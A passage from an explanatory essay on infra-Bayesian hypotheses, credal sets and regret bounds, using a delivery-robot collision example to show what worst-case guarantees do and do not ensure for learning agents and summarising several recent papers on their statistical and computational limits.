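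An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can assign each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. This *credal set* must be closed and convex, so that it includes every mixture of its members. On each round, the environment may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that happened before.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can go through an empty corridor or a crowded hall. Under one hypothesis, a trip through the corridor avoids a collision with probability 99%, and a trip through the hall does so with a probability between 95% and 99.9%, depending on how people behave. This hypothesis can be true even if people react differently every day or change their behaviour because of the robot. An ordinary Bayesian model would have to give the right probability for each of those reactions.

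The agent judges an action by its worst case under the hypothesis, so the corridor has a value of 0.99 and the hall 0.95. The value V of the whole hypothesis is the highest of these, 0.99. Over T rounds, regret is TV minus the expected total reward. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for each trip without a collision, then

expected collisions ≤ T(1 − V) + regret.

With 10,000 trips, that is 100 collisions plus the regret.

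More than one hypothesis can be true. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that the hall is at least 99.5% safe, the regret bound also applies to it, and the limit falls to 50 collisions plus the regret. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with low regret against every hypothesis in the class does about as well as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees, or better.

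The remaining assumption is that at least one hypothesis in the class is true. The designers can ensure this by including the hypothesis that anything can happen, but its value is zero, so the resulting guarantee allows the robot 10,000 collisions in 10,000 trips. Vaguer hypotheses are more likely to be true but give weaker guarantees. To guarantee that an AI system's actions in the open world are safe, a hypothesis may still need a lot of accurate detail about how people and other computers will respond.

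This approach also does not solve the two-door trap. Behind the fatal door, every action leads to a loss, so a hypothesis of this kind can be true of that world only if it allows a loss after every action. Its value is then zero, so the agent meets the regret bound whatever it does. Models with changing situations avoid this by starting afresh after each episode, but that would be impossible after a real disaster.

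### How fast can such an agent learn?

The basic setting comes from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), which treats it as a game between an agent that chooses actions and an adversary that chooses from the credal sets. For classes in which the hypotheses are linear constraints, Kosoy proved a regret bound that grows as √T and as the square of the dimension of the hypothesis space. Appel and Kosoy made the bound linear in the dimension, so with ten dimensions it is a tenth as large, ignoring logarithms.

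Their general method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the market keeps making forecasts that a true hypothesis rules out, that hypothesis reliably profits. It can't profit forever, because it would end up with more than all the wealth. With 1,000 hypotheses and 99% confidence, the market's total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most 12.2, however many rounds there are. (The error on each round is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.)

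This isn't enough by itself, because a forecast can be compatible with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis is that an action succeeds at least 70% of the time, the real rate is 80%, and the market forecasts 90%. Bets based on the hypothesis never profit, because 90% is consistent with it. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. Over 10,000 rounds, this keeps the total overestimate below about 470 with 99% confidence, an average of 4.7 percentage points per round. Over a million rounds, the bound on the average falls to about 0.5 points.

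For agents that move through a series of situations, the paper's regret bound is H√(S³AT), up to constants and logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of situations, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. This bound grows as √T, while the best earlier one grew as T^(2/3). If we ignore the constants and logarithms, then with 10 steps, 20 situations and 5 actions, the new bound falls below 0.01 per episode only after about 40 billion episodes. The paper also gives no efficient algorithm for this case.

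Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case that a computer can handle efficiently, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. A simple version of their learner keeps an estimate of which averages are possible for each action. It chooses the action with the best worst case under this estimate, repeats it for a block of rounds (10,000 if there are a million in total), and widens the estimate if the average outcome falls outside it. The learner never needs to learn about possibilities that the adversary doesn't use.

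The simple version has a regret of about T^(2/3), and a refined version achieves √T, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. No learner can improve on √T in general. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small extensions of the setting are NP-hard, so an efficient method for richer hypotheses may not exist. In the robot example, part of the regret is extra collisions while the robot learns. A regret of √T would mean about 1,000 extra collisions in a million trips.

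Software for such agents is at an early stage. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof of concept in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and a situation that does not change. Their agent can average over some hypotheses and consider only the worst case for others. In an environment with uncertainty of the worst-case kind, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary agents. This shows that the method can run, but the lower regret is to be expected from an agent that optimizes for the worst case. The agent also chose the better option in Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice.

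### Doing without a true hypothesis

Regret bounds with ordinary comparators need no true hypothesis, complete or partial. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* is an early defence of them for this reason, and answers the charge that non-Bayesian methods need strong modelling assumptions. Steinhardt's example is a gambler who sees other people's bets before each horse race and can guarantee doing almost as well as the best of them without knowing how horse races work. With a billion other gamblers and 10,000 races, the exponential-weights bound guarantees that the gambler's expected number of losing bets is at most 322 more than the best gambler's.

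A 2014 reply, *Adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, objected that problems with an adversary belong to game theory, not statistics. That classification matters less than what the guarantee covers. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys algorithms that make predictions "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes". These algorithms can meet their targets whatever the outcomes are, but, as with all regret bounds, the guarantee covers only the rounds that take place.

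Choosing the comparators also means assuming some structure. Suppose the designers try to avoid this by including one expert for every possible sequence of 10,000 pass-or-block verdicts. One of these experts is always right, but the regret bound becomes 5,887 errors, more than the 5,000 expected from coin flips. The guarantee is useful only if a much smaller class contains an expert that does well.

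For prediction, partial hypotheses don't have to be true either. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) assumes that one is true, and shows that the number of mistakes in N rounds is then roughly constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, depending on the hypothesis class. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) drops this assumption. For hypotheses that allow several correct labels, it proves a regret bound of order √(dN ln N), where d measures the complexity of the class. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible labels.

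For agents that act, Kosoy and Pathak chose partial truth because agnostic guarantees usually cannot be achieved, as with the 20-step lock. They also argue that complete truth is unrealistic when agents learn about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in that class may not belong to it, so each player may face an opponent that their own assumption ruled out. Appel and Kosoy mention a compromise that keeps complete models but lets them be slightly wrong, in which case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This usually requires the model to be nearly right in every situation, but realistic approximations often fail badly in some.
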